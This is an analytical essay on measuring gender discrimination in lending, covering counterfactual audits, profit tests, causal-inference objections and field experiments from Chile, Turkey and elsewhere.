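The mortgage results can't show whether the banks had a good reason to lend women less, because they measure whether women accepted loans, not whether they repaid them. About 2% of the New York women who turned down an offer would have accepted the larger loan they would have been offered as men, and 0.4% of those who accepted would have turned it down. A woman can accept a loan and then struggle to repay it, so Majumdar and colleagues turn to the other two datasets for evidence on repayment.

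### Counting defaults in German Credit

In German Credit, 12.33% of the men who defaulted would have repaid on women's terms, while only 0.97% of the men who repaid would have defaulted. These percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. Borrowers repaid 700 of the dataset's loans and defaulted on 300. To convert the percentages into numbers of loans, the table assumes that men and women both defaulted at that rate, or on 30 of every 100 loans.

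| Per 100 loans | New repayments | New defaults | Net change in defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's terms to men, total | 3.7 | 0.7 | −3.0 |
| Women's terms to men, direct | 3.7 | 0.3 | −3.4 |
| Men's terms to women, total | 1.3 | 1.9 | +0.6 |
| Men's terms to women, direct | 1.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Three fewer defaults in every 100 loans would matter to a bank, but the figure depends on the dataset's unusually high share of defaults. If only 5 men in 100 had defaulted, the same percentages would mean that about 0.6 in 100 would repay instead of defaulting and 0.9 would default instead of repaying, so giving men women's terms would slightly increase defaults. The two changes balance when about 7 men in 100 default.

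The estimate is also fragile, since it could rest on as few as nine men. In the 2025 preprint, Majumdar and colleagues gave the percentages as 8% and 1%, which would mean 1.7 fewer defaults per 100 loans instead of 3.0. Because the sex column is faulty, these results could show at most how loan terms affect repayment.

The pattern persisted among borrowers selected with the equalized-odds predictor. Among the men it would have approved who defaulted, 9.1% would have repaid on women's terms.

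### Do the results justify smaller loans for women?

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that differences in repayment do not explain women's worse terms. They also suggest that men may be the ones discriminated against, because their apparently generous loans make them more likely to default.

The total-effect estimates in both datasets fit the simpler explanation that men's terms are slightly riskier for everyone. At Home Credit, if one borrower in ten defaulted, giving women men's terms would add about 0.2 defaults per 100 loans, and giving men women's terms would prevent about 0.2. A lender could cite this as a reason to be more cautious with all its customers, but it would not justify being cautious only with women.

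The Home Credit result is weak evidence either way because the change in terms is so small. The total effect on women's loans was at most 1.3% of the average loan, and few people would default because they had borrowed 1.3% more. Data from a lender that gave women much smaller loans would provide a better test of whether repayment justifies the gap.

Lenders could check these estimates by offering different terms to randomly chosen customers and seeing who repays. Majumdar and colleagues recommend small trials of this kind but did not run one.

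### Giving men women's terms

As a remedy, Majumdar and colleagues simulate giving every man the terms he would have had as a woman. They report the lender's average loss from default and the borrower's average interest cost, in rupees for Home Credit and marks for German Credit.

| Dataset | Measure | Women | Men, actual terms | Men, women's terms | Change for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | Lender's loss | 586,693 | 576,590 | 568,157 | −1.5% |
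| | Borrower's interest | 290,209 | 422,114 | 391,111 | −7.3% |
| German Credit | Lender's loss | 1,221 | 1,164 | 940 | −19.2% |
| | Borrower's interest | 312 | 496 | 394 | −20.5% |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fairer terms benefit both banks and borrowers. However, neither dataset records interest rates, so the interest costs rest on assumptions stated in the preprint. For German Credit, they assume that everyone paid 10% a year. Under that assumption, men pay less interest mainly because they borrow less for less time, and someone who needed the larger loan might not see that as a benefit. For Home Credit, they assume that every loan lasted 15 years, so each 1,000 rupees off the monthly instalment counts as 180,000 rupees saved, however long the loan really lasted.

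Home Credit's loss figures are suspiciously high. The formula counts a repaid loan as a loss of zero, so if one man in ten defaulted, an average loss of 577,000 rupees would require defaulted loans averaging about 5.8 million rupees. This may be because the original Home Credit data use 1 for borrowers with payment difficulties and 0 for everyone else, while the formula requires the reverse. If nobody switched the codes, most of the reported loss is money that borrowers repaid. The German figures don't have this problem, since an average loss of 1,164 marks with 30% of loans in default implies defaulted loans averaging about 3,900 marks.

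The remedy would also do nothing for women who want larger loans, because it closes the gap by lending men less. If the complaint is that women borrow too little, a bank would have to test whether it could safely lend them more.

A more useful proposal is to adjust risk scores for loan terms. If a man defaulted because his loan was too large, a score based on that default makes him look less reliable than he would have been with a smaller loan. Majumdar and colleagues therefore average each man's estimated risk over the range of terms that women received. This lowered men's estimated risk, especially in the German Credit data. The same method could help women if a lender gave them terms that were harder to repay.

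### The profit test

A lender can charge women too much even if every covariate it uses predicts repayment. Coots and colleagues found evidence of this in their audit of the American online lender. They tested the lender's prices as a whole instead of judging its covariates one at a time.

Coots and colleagues use a test based on an idea of the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets interest rates that accurately reflect risk, it should earn about the same return on loans to each group. A higher return on one group suggests that the lender charged those borrowers more than their risk warranted. Using 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, they added up the money lent and repaid each month, separately for women and men, and calculated the annual return for each group. It was 9.1% on women's loans and 8.3% on men's. The test does not require estimating what a woman would have earned or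 borrowed as a man.

Comparing default rates would be simpler but can mislead. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and approves everyone whose chance of default is below 10%. If most of the women it approves have a 2% risk and most of the men have an 8% risk, women will default less often, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the lender set a stricter limit for them. Testing for a stricter limit requires comparing the borrowers just inside it, but a default rate averages over all approved borrowers. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

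The profit test avoids the problem if the lender aims for the same return on every loan, because the average return then equals the return on borrowers near the limit. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, an earlier version of the study, that their argument depends critically on lenders being indifferent to risk. But this lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so the average returns on two groups could differ without any discrimination.

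But the lender's attitude to risk can't explain the gap here. The lender set slightly higher target returns for men and lost a larger share of the money it lent them. Men's loans should therefore have been a little more profitable than women's, but they were less profitable. Coots and colleagues also found that women defaulted slightly less often than men who paid the same interest rate.

Another possibility is that men shop around more and accept only good offers. To test this, Coots and colleagues used records of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 and estimated the returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for. Women's loans were still more profitable. This check is less certain than the main result because it uses the behavior of people who took loans to predict returns on loans to people who did not.

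Correcting the overestimate of women's risk might not make their loans cheaper. In a simulation with the corrected model, women's average interest rate stayed about the same while men's rose by 0.3 percentage points. Some women would presumably pay less, but the model would also approve more women, and an average can't show how much any individual woman would gain.

The profit test can't detect unfair rejections. A lender could turn away creditworthy women at random, offer fair prices to the rest and earn the same return on both groups. The test also can't detect smaller loans, because the annual return doesn't depend on the size of the loan. If a woman borrows $10,000 and an equally reliable man borrows $20,000 at the same rate, the returns are identical. So the profit test can't check the counterfactual audit's main finding, that women borrow less than they would as men. None of the audit's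 four datasets includes the interest rate, so the audit can't check whether women pay too much interest.

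## The objection that gender cannot be changed with all else held fixed

To measure the total, direct and path-specific effects, an auditor must separate a borrower's gender from the rest of her file. Some critics think this is impossible because jobs, career breaks and household roles are part of what gender is.

Suppose a bank lends $90,000 to men with full-time jobs. It lends $25,000 less to part-time workers and $5,000 less to women. A woman with a part-time job borrows $60,000, but as a man she would have worked full-time and borrowed $90,000. If part-time work is a covariate, the direct effect of gender is $5,000 and the indirect effect is $25,000. But suppose the bank lends less to part-time workers because its managers think of part-time work as something mothers do. Then the bank is arguably responding to gender when it responds to the job. An auditor who accepts this would change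 the job along with the gender and report a direct effect of $30,000 and no indirect effect.

### The manipulation objection

An older objection comes from the statistician Paul Holland, who argued in 1986 that a personal attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment because experimenters cannot manipulate it. His slogan was "No causation without manipulation." A researcher can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but can't change a 40-year-old applicant's sex and leave her otherwise the same person.

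Kohler-Hausmann (2019) describes a related problem of timing in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*. People have a race and a sex before they have an education, a career or savings, so race or sex may affect all of these. An analyst who holds them fixed may remove part of that effect.

The usual answer is that practical limits don't matter. The economist James Heckman, for example, argues that an effect can be well defined in theory even if no data could reveal it. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that practical limits are not the real problem.

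The imagined change also has to be relevant to the complaint. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, considers a thought experiment in which scientists alter a fetus's genes to change the future child's race. This would be the wrong comparison for a job candidate rejected last week, because someone who had lived a whole life as a member of another race might never have applied. The total effect in a lending audit has the same weakness. If the part-time worker had lived her whole life as a man, she might have wanted a different house or no loan at all.

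### The social-construction objection

Kohler-Hausmann's own objection would stand even if someone could change a person's race overnight. The 2019 article is mainly about race and policing, but it extends the analysis to credit and, with modifications, to sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the case for sex. Their argument has four steps:

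1. A causal graph treats sex and each covariate as distinct things, linked by mechanisms that an analyst can alter one at a time. This assumption, called modularity, is what lets an auditor change gender while holding income fixed.
2. Sex as a social status consists partly of social facts, such as which careers people consider suitable for women. Sex does not cause these facts, just as August does not cause summer in the Northern Hemisphere. August is part of summer.
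3. Changing these facts changes what it means to be a woman, and the altered category may no longer have the same effects.
4. The line between sex and its supposed effects is therefore not a fact that an analyst can discover, and separating direct from indirect effects has "few normative or metaphysical justifications".

They compare sex with religion. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and still be Catholic. But if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, Catholicism would be a different religion, and we couldn't assume that being Catholic would affect people's lives as it does now.

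The objection is stronger against predictions about whole groups than against an audit that changes one borrower's gender. Such an audit leaves society as it is, so part-time work keeps its present meaning. At the second invented bank, by contrast, the prediction that equal incomes would cut the gap from $44,000 to $14,000 assumes that the bank would keep its present rule, but lenders might come to see female applicants differently if women generally earned as much as men.

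Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make a moral argument that applies even to a single borrower. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but rejecting women is a different and worse kind of wrong, because people across society treat women as a type, suited to some roles and not to others. In a causal graph, many of those patterns lie on indirect paths, so an auditor who isolates the direct effect sets aside the facts that explain why that effect matters.

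This is a good reason not to treat the direct effect as a complete account of discrimination. But it doesn't show that the $5,000 is meaningless, because a measurement can be correct even if it takes a separate argument to show why it matters.

Kohler-Hausmann does not reject experiments either. The article's title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup and gets a $50,000 bank loan with no collateral, credit or identification. Kohler-Hausmann thinks such a comparison can be evidence of discrimination, but only because we already believe that a Black customer and a white customer deserve the same treatment. In another example, a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts. If employers preferred the woman, few people would say the experiment had isolated the effect of sex, since a skirt means something different on a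 man. A part-time job might raise the same problem, since a lender could see it as normal for a mother but as a sign of trouble for a man.

Phenomenal World (2019) asks whether path-specific methods can answer this objection, since they still start by switching race or gender at the top of a causal graph. But an auditor who treated the path through part-time work as unacceptable would count the full $30,000 at the example bank without having to decide whether the job is part of gender.

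### Changing the gender that the lender perceives

The most common reply is to study decision-makers' perceptions of traits such as race and sex instead of the traits themselves, as Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. A researcher can change the loan officer's perception of a borrower's sex, though not the sex itself, by putting a man's name on a woman's application.

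In the blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that the hypothetical change in a trait begins when the decision-maker first perceives it. A woman's income and job come before that moment, so a researcher can hold them fixed. Anything the loan officer records later, such as how confident she seemed, may result from seeing a woman. Kohler-Hausmann gives an example from a lawsuit over traffic stops. The judge faulted an expert for not adjusting for how drivers behaved toward the police, although the police could observe that behavior only after stopping them.

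By changing perceived gender, an audit can measure a direct effect at the moment of decision. At the example bank, changing the name would raise the offer from $60,000 to $65,000. But the audit can't measure the total effect this way. As Weinberger points out about job applicants, an employer's perception of a candidate can't explain how the candidate came to have their present qualifications. Similarly, the loan officer's perception of the woman today did not cause her to take a part-time job years ago. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge this limit, writing that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events" (quoted in Kohler-Hausmann).

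The reply doesn't fit every lender. Software that never receives gender has no moment of perception, unless it infers gender from other entries.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that people do not perceive race separately from everything else. They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. They also imagine a Black person and a white person arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighborhood in Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find the location surprising only for the white person, so giving both files the same location makes them differ in how surprising the location seems.

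If women usually earn less than men, an income of $46,000 might make a woman look like a high earner and a man look like a low one. Statistics can't settle whether the two deserve the same loan, so someone has to make that judgment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this point to a study by Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees with similar files at similar rates, and who concluded that perceived race had limited effects on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that whether this counts as equal treatment depends on how prosecutors ought to interpret an arrest record when one group faces a higher risk of arrest.

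The objection affects how we interpret the direct effect more than whether it exists. If a loan officer offers $60,000 to Mary and $65,000 to Mark on the same file, the name changed the offer by $5,000, whether the officer dislikes women or thinks a woman's part-time job is less secure. But we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, and a difference of zero would not prove that the bank treats women fairly.

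### Splitting gender into components

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) suggest dividing race into elements, such as a person's name, neighborhood and dialect, and studying some of them separately. In a loan application, the elements of gender might include a name, a part-time job and a career break.

A researcher could vary each element separately on otherwise identical applications. At the example bank, changing the name from a woman's to a man's adds $5,000 to the loan, and changing the job from part-time to full-time adds $25,000. People who disagree about whether part-time work is part of gender can still agree on these figures. However, the experiment doesn't give a single figure for gender. It also can't measure the total effect, because it shows how much the bank deducts for part-time work but not whether this woman would have worked full-time as a man.

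Kohler-Hausmann objects that the image of a bundle suggests each stick would have the same effect alone as it has in the bundle, whereas a stick may matter only because of its place in the whole. For example, a bank might penalize part-time work only when a woman does it. Researchers can partly address this by testing combinations, such as a part-time job under both a man's and a woman's name. But they still could not learn how banks would treat part-time work in a society where men did it as often as women.

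### Changing the signals of gender

Weinberger thinks the bundle also leaves out why experimenters choose the changes they do. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), for example, sent employers résumés under typically Black or white names. They excluded names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American but which survey respondents did not identify that way. The names mattered to the experiment because they signaled race to employers.

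Weinberger calls this kind of change a signal manipulation. The experimenter gives the résumé a name the applicant would plausibly have had if they were another race. The result is evidence about race, although only the name has changed.

Weinberger argues that race can be socially constructed without being identical to the signals by which people recognize it, just as a painting's authenticity is different from what a catalog says about it. The value people place on authentic paintings is a social convention, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes. But a researcher could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

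This also answers one of Kohler-Hausmann's examples, an imaginary society in which people step off the sidewalk for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. She argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effects of capes would miss the social hierarchy. Weinberger agrees that dressing a commoner in a cape would not explain the hierarchy, but thinks it would be a good test of whether people treat Royals differently on sidewalks.

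Researchers can define the same direct effect using signals instead of perceptions, and then they don't need to know who noticed the applicant's gender or when, which is useful if a committee makes the decision. Weinberger also keeps race in the causal model as a possible cause of a person's qualifications, through earlier decisions by people who responded to the same signals. Researchers can test those earlier decisions too, as Bohren and colleagues did with recommendation letters. Such tests could identify the part of the indirect effect that comes from other people's discrimination, without imagining the woman's whole life as a man.

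The method works badly when almost anything can be a signal. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics commissioned a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This does not rule out discrimination against Clinton, because people may judge the same smile differently in a man. But if the actor should have smiled less, it is hard to say what else the production should have changed. Weinberger concludes that a claim about the effect of gender has no clear causal meaning when the list of signals is open-ended.

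A short online loan application, where only the name reveals gender, is therefore much easier to test than a long meeting about a business plan. A file that mentions maternity leave falls in between, because changing the name alone would leave an obvious clue. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal is partly a social and moral question, so the method does not settle how to classify the part-time job.

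### Describing gender at two levels

A more recent reply keeps race or gender itself as the cause. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) argues that both the critics and their earlier opponents wrongly assume that everything relevant must appear in one causal graph.

Their example is a bird that has learned to peck at red objects. We can say that the bird pecked because the object was red, or because it was crimson. Putting both colors in the same graph would violate modularity, because nobody can change an object from red to blue and leave it crimson. But each color can have its own graph, with a key that translates crimson and scarlet into red. Gender can likewise appear in one graph and its components in another, with a key that specifies which components make someone a woman or a man.

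The key must satisfy causal consistency, which means that different ways of making the same change must have at least approximately the same effect. If the key for the example bank includes names and appearance but not jobs, an experiment that changes only the name gives the right answer, $5,000. If the key also includes part-time work, that experiment misses most of the effect, because changing both the name and the job adds $30,000. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a broad view of race could challenge résumé experiments on these grounds.

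The two-level method can't determine which key is right. Mossé and colleagues leave that to moral and empirical argument, so an auditor who reports a direct effect of $5,000 still has to justify not counting part-time work as part of gender.

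## Whether lenders or borrowers set the loan terms

The counterfactual audit assumes that the lender chooses the loan amount, but most applicants ask for a particular amount. If the lender agrees to it, the borrower has chosen the amount, and a gap between women's and men's loans may only mean that they asked for different amounts.

Other research treats the loan amount as something the applicant can change. Majumdar and colleagues adapted their synthetic loans from work on recourse, which studies what rejected applicants could do to get a better decision. Their preprint still lists the amount as "actionable", along with income and savings.

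Suppose a bank lends people whatever they ask for, up to four times their income. A woman earns $80,000 and borrows $260,000. As a man, she would have earned $90,000 and asked for $290,000. As a man who still earned $80,000, she would have asked for $270,000. The total effect of gender on her loan is therefore $30,000 and the direct effect is $10,000, even though the bank ignores gender and lends everyone in the example what they ask for.

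If the bank limits women to 3.5 times their income, the most this woman could borrow falls from $320,000 to $280,000, but she still asks for $260,000 and gets it. Her total and direct effects stay the same, so for a customer like her, the audit's result is the same whether or not the bank discriminates.

The audit leaves out what borrowers request. Gender can affect the terms people ask for, and those requests affect the terms they get. If the auditor has no record of requests, the direct effect will include any difference in requests that the covariates don't explain.

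### What the mortgage records call the loan amount

US lenders report one loan amount for each mortgage application. Compliance Cohort's *HMDA Loan Amount For Counteroffers*, a blog post about the disclosure rules, quotes the official commentary on which amount to report. If an applicant accepts a counteroffer for a different amount, the lender reports the amount granted. If the applicant turns the counteroffer down or doesn't reply, the lender reports the amount first requested. The commentary in force in 2017, the year of the audit's mortgage data, had almost the same wording.

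The records of a completed mortgage include the amount lent, but not whether the bank or the borrower chose it. A woman who asked for $260,000 and got it looks the same in these records as a woman who asked for $290,000 and settled for $260,000. An audit of lenders needs to tell them apart because the bank reduced only the second woman's loan.

The commentary is less clear about mortgages that the bank approved and the applicant then declined, which the audit counts as bad outcomes. In BankersOnline's *HMDA Reg C "Approved Not Accepted"*, a banker describes a customer who applied to refinance $100,000. The banker had the amount changed to $98,000 because the customer owed less than expected on the old loan. The bank approved the loan, but the customer declined it, and the banker could find no instruction on which amount to report. For these mortgages, the audit's data may therefore mix amounts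 that applicants requested with amounts that banks offered.

Majumdar and colleagues kept only completed loans and approved loans that the applicant declined. If lenders record rejected counteroffers as denials, the audit leaves them out, which would remove many of the cases in which the bank and the borrower disagreed about the amount.

The amount a home buyer asks to borrow depends mostly on the price of the house and the size of the deposit. Someone who buys a $325,000 house with a 20% deposit asks for $260,000. The lender chooses neither the price nor the deposit, though its lending limit may force the buyer to find a cheaper house or a larger deposit.

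In the 2018 mortgages that Fang and colleagues studied, women borrowed a smaller share of their homes' value than men did. Dividing the average loans by the average shares suggests that the women's homes were worth roughly $296,000 and the men's $319,000. By this rough estimate, cheaper homes account for about half of the $30,500 gap in average loan size, and the smaller share borrowed accounts for the rest.

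The most a bank would lend someone is a better measure of the bank's decision than the amount they borrow. Some buyers ask for a preapproval, which tells them this limit before they choose a house. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, describes a preapproval as a written commitment to lend "up to a specified amount". Suppose a bank would lend a woman and a man up to $350,000 each, and she borrows $260,000 while he borrows $290,000. The $30,000 gap comes from the borrowers. If the bank would lend her only $300,000 but they both borrow $280,000, the bank has treated her worse even though the recorded loan amounts are equal.

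The audit includes preapproval among the lender's decisions, but the preprint gives no results for it, and the buyer has to request one. The direct effects of about $7,000 in New York and $3,000 in Texas could therefore come from the lenders, or from women and men with similar finances choosing different houses and deposits.

### Mortgages that rest on two incomes

Couples often borrow together, but the audit dropped the information about co-applicants. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Summary of Reportable HMDA Data* (2015) defines reported income as the gross annual income the lender relied on in making the credit decision. If a lender relied on two salaries, the audit's data show one borrower with a high income.

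This can create an apparent effect of gender where none exists. Suppose every woman and man earns $60,000, and a bank lends three times the income on the form. Couples put the man's name first more often, so 60% of applications that name a man first are joint, compared with 30% of those that name a woman first.

| First-named applicant | Joint applications | Average income on the form | Average loan |
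|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 30% | $78,000 | $234,000 |
| Man | 60% | $96,000 | $288,000 |

The audit would report an average total effect of $54,000, all of it through income, even though women and men earn the same and the bank treats them the same. If a couple swapped their names on the form, a man's loan would be recorded as a woman's, but the amount would stay the same.

Joint applications can also produce a direct effect. Suppose the bank lends couples $10,000 more than a single person with the same total income, because two earners are less likely to lose all their income at once. If 60% of men's applications at a given income are joint and 30% of women's are, the men will borrow $3,000 more on average. The auditor has held income fixed and doesn't know about the co-applicants, so the $3,000 looks like an effect of gender itself.

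An auditor could check for this by repeating the analysis with only people who applied alone, much as Blascak and Tranfaglia did in their study of credit card limits. The results would apply only to people who borrow alone, but each income would belong to the person whose gender is on the form.

### The price of the goods at Home Credit

The price of the goods is a covariate in the Home Credit data, so the direct effect on the loan amount measures only how much people borrow relative to that price. A woman who buys an item for 500,000 rupees and pays 10% up front borrows 450,000. With the price fixed, her loan can change only if she pays a different share up front or the lender adds something to the loan, such as a fee.

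This is a sensible comparison if customers choose the goods first and then ask for credit. But some may choose after hearing how much they can borrow. Suppose a lender offers women up to 500,000 rupees and men up to 600,000, and everyone spends the full amount. The women buy cheaper goods because their limit is lower. An auditor who holds the price fixed will find a direct effect of zero, and the lender's discrimination will appear as an indirect effect through the women's choice of goods.

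The neural network can't detect this mistake, because the auditor specifies that the covariates come before the loan terms. An auditor could repeat the analysis without the price of the goods. The direct effect would then include differences in what women and men buy, whatever the reason. Reporting both versions would show how much the result depends on treating the price as a fact about the customer.

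### Requests and approvals in Brazil and Chile

Agier and Szafarz reduced the problem in Brazil by comparing the size of each loan with the scale of the borrower's project. If women get smaller loans than men with similar projects, the difference is closer to a direct effect of the lender's decision. But the study used existing records, so it could have missed other differences between the women and the men. In *Bad Taste*, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2020) also question how far the Brazilian study's finding on refusals applies elsewhere. The average loan in that study was only about $300, and a lender may see little risk in approving anyone for so small an amount.

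In an experiment in Chile, Montoya and colleagues decided what people would ask for. They recruited 404 people aged 25 to 35 and randomly assigned each of them four loan requests to email to four loan officers. The requests ranged from $1,500 over one year to $13,500 over five years. Because banks in Chile check applicants' identities, the researchers used real people rather than invented ones. The women and men had similar education, incomes, debts and credit histories. Participants all used a standard text and were not allowed to negotiate. They sent 1,313 of the 1,616 planned requests.

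The officers approved about 35% of the men's requests. The approval rate for women was 6.4 percentage points lower (18.3% in relative terms). This is an estimate of the direct effect of gender on approval, since the women and men had similar finances and asked for the same loans. The bias came from officers who had said in an earlier survey that they would prefer mostly male clients. Their approval rate for women was 54% lower than for men, while the other officers did not discriminate.

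By contrast, among the 408 approved loans, women got $94 more than men who had asked for the same amount, a difference well within the margin of error (about $230 less to $415 more). Interest rates were almost identical. The amount requested, the bank, the week and a few other factors together account for 89% of the variation in approved amounts. Officers who approved loans seem mostly to have given people what they asked for.

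The comparison of approved loans is weaker evidence than the comparison of approval rates, because the officers had turned down more of the women. If they held women to a higher standard, the women they approved may have been safer borrowers who deserved better terms than the men. Montoya and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing loan sizes relative to income, and found no major difference between the approved women and men.

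Outside the experiment, official records of bank instalment loans in Chile from 2013 to 2016 show that women requested 9.9% less than men on average. Montoya and colleagues suggest that women's lower wages may explain this. The same records show practically no gender gap in approvals after adjusting for income, debt history, credit score and other factors.

The experiment suggests that women's smaller requests could account for most of the gap in loan amounts between Chilean men and women. The banks did discriminate, but in their approvals, which an audit of loan terms leaves out. An auditor who had only the approved loans would probably follow the audit's assumption and attribute the gap in amounts to the banks.

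This may not be true of mortgages, which are much larger and give a lender more reason to limit the amount. The people in the experiment were also young, and few were already customers of the banks they wrote to. They knew the study was about gender, and some took part because they wanted to campaign against discrimination, although the standard text gave them little chance to influence the result. The officers may also have noticed differences between the women and the men that the researchers did not measure.

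### One file under two names in Turkey

Brock and De Haas avoided differences between applicants by having Turkish loan officers judge the same 100 business files under women's and men's names. Officers earned points toward prizes for each file they reviewed and for approving loans that had been repaid, and lost points for approving loans that had defaulted.

The rejection rate was 0.8 percentage points lower under women's names, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 4.0 points higher. The officers may therefore have had a modest bias in either direction that the experiment was too small to detect. After provisionally approving an application, they were about 6 percentage points more likely to require a guarantor from a woman than from a man, a relative difference of 26%.

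Among good applications, those for loans that businesses had repaid in reality, the officers asked for a guarantor in 20% of cases when the applicant had a man's name and 30% when the applicant had a woman's name. The gap was nearly 15 percentage points in industries where men own most of the firms, but it was small and not statistically significant in industries with more female owners. The officers did not think women were less likely to repay, so a difference in perceived risk does not explain the gap.

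This experiment estimates the direct effect of perceived gender on two decisions that clearly belong to the lender, because nobody asks to provide a guarantor. Montoya and colleagues object that the officers made abstract decisions in a laboratory and never dealt with the applicants. But the officers seem to have taken the task seriously, since they approved 72% of the loans that had been repaid in reality and 53% of those that had gone bad.

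The finding also complicates the proposal to study only people who applied for a mortgage alone. If lenders ask women more often than men to bring in someone else to support a loan, then lenders partly decide whether an application is joint. An auditor who excluded joint applications would miss that influence.

### Evidence that lenders influence the amount

The main results from Turkey don't include an effect on loan size, but a smaller study tested for one. According to Brock and De Haas, Alibhai and colleagues (2019) emailed 77 Turkish loan officers and asked them to divide a sum of money among four invented applications with randomly assigned genders. The officers gave less to the women. This is a direct effect of gender on loan size, though officers dividing a fixed sum have to choose between applicants, which they may not have to do in ordinary lending.

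The more recent study in Peru by Arraiz and colleagues suggests that loan officers can affect real loans too, since the gender gap in loan size was significant only where officers, rather than a test score, decided. If women had just wanted smaller loans, the gap should have been similar in both cases. However, the gap where a test score decided could still be large even though it wasn't significant, and the loans included borrowing from other lenders.

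The assumption that lenders set the terms is safer for interest rates, because borrowers don't ask to pay more. Brock and De Haas cite Alesina, Lotti and Mistrulli (2013), who found in Italy's credit registry that firms owned by women paid higher rates and had to provide a guarantee more often. Borrowers can still affect their rates by comparing offers. The counterfactual audit has no data on rates.

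The next table sets out what each study holds fixed and what it can estimate.

| Study | What it holds fixed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage audit, Majumdar and colleagues | Recorded covariates | A direct effect that may include differences in requests |
| Home Credit audit, Majumdar and colleagues | Recorded covariates, including the price of the goods | The direct effect on borrowing relative to the price |
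| Agier and Szafarz, Brazil | Recorded covariates and the scale of the project | An approximate direct effect on loan size |
| Montoya and colleagues, Chile | The request and, approximately, the applicant's finances | The direct effect on approval, with a weaker estimate for terms |
| Brock and De Haas, Turkey | Everything in the file except the name | The direct effect on rejections and guarantors |
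| Arraiz and colleagues, Peru | Recorded background | The gap in borrowing when officers decide and when a test score does |

The experiments in Chile and Turkey can't estimate an indirect effect, because they give women and men the same finances. They also remove any effect of gender on what people ask for. That makes them good tests of lenders' conduct, but they can't explain why women in the real market borrow less.

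### Treating the request as a separate step

A lender that audits itself could avoid much of the problem, because it may have the original request, its own limit and the final loan for each customer. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that most datasets omit the negotiation between the bank and the borrower, and they call for data that include it.

With these records, the auditor could measure the effect of gender on the request and on the limit separately. At the bank that lends men up to four times their income and women up to 3.5 times, the woman earning $80,000 would have asked for $10,000 more as a man with the same income, and her limit would have been $40,000 higher. The difference in requests describes what borrowers want. To learn what the bank does, the auditor needs the difference in limits, which the $10,000 direct effect on her loan does not measure.

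A request can still depend on the lender. A woman who expects a refusal may ask for less, and a loan officer may suggest an amount to her before she fills in the form. If the auditor holds her request fixed, the direct effect leaves out part of the lender's influence. The same happens when an auditor holds fixed a credit score that the lender's past decisions have lowered. Comparing offers with requests is most reliable when applicants name an amount before they have any contact with the lender, as they did in the Chilean experiment.

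## Whether the effects can be estimated from loan records

Even if a lender alone sets the loan terms, its records may not contain enough information to separate the effects of gender. The average total effect is the easiest to estimate, because this requires only a fair comparison between women and men. Estimating the direct effect also requires a record of everything else that influenced the loan, which outside auditors rarely have.

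### What each effect requires

| Estimate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Mean total effect | Apart from the effects of gender, the women and men in the records do not differ in anything that affects their loans |
| Mean direct effect | The same, plus a record of every covariate the lender used and no hidden common cause of the covariates and the loan terms |
| Median effect, or the effect on one borrower | The requirements for the mean, plus an assumption about which man's loan each woman would have had |
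| Effect of the loan terms on repayment | No hidden common cause of the loan terms and repayment |

Estimating the direct effect also requires overlap, meaning that the records contain both women and men with similar covariates. If every part-time worker in the data were a woman, we couldn't use the data to estimate what the bank lends to men who work part-time. Majumdar and colleagues support the overlap assumption in their 2025 preprint by showing that women and men received similar ranges of loan terms, but this doesn't show whether any man in the mortgage data shares a particular woman's combination of 12 covariates.

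### Covariates missing from the records

Suppose a bank lends everyone three times their income and ignores gender. Its salaried female customers earn $50,000 and its salaried male customers earn $60,000, so the men borrow $30,000 more. The direct effect of gender is zero, and the whole difference is an indirect effect through income. But an auditor whose data show only that these customers have salaries, not how much they earn, would report a direct effect of $30,000.

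If the data also included education, and education accounted for $4,000 of the difference in income, the auditor would report an indirect effect of $12,000 and a direct effect of $18,000. Adding a covariate can move part of the gap from one effect to the other.

The Home Credit audit has this weakness because Majumdar and colleagues selected covariates that include each borrower's type of income but not the amount. Apart from the faulty German Credit results, only one effect in the audit is mostly direct. Women's Home Credit instalments would be about 700 rupees higher if the women were men with the same recorded covariates. If such men earn more than the women, they can afford larger instalments, and some or all of the 700 rupees may be an effect of income.

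The 2017 mortgage data include income but not credit scores or the debt-to-income ratio. Lenders began reporting that ratio only in 2018, according to *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026), a study of race and mortgage denials. If women owe more than men with the same income, a lender's caution about debt would look like a direct effect of gender.

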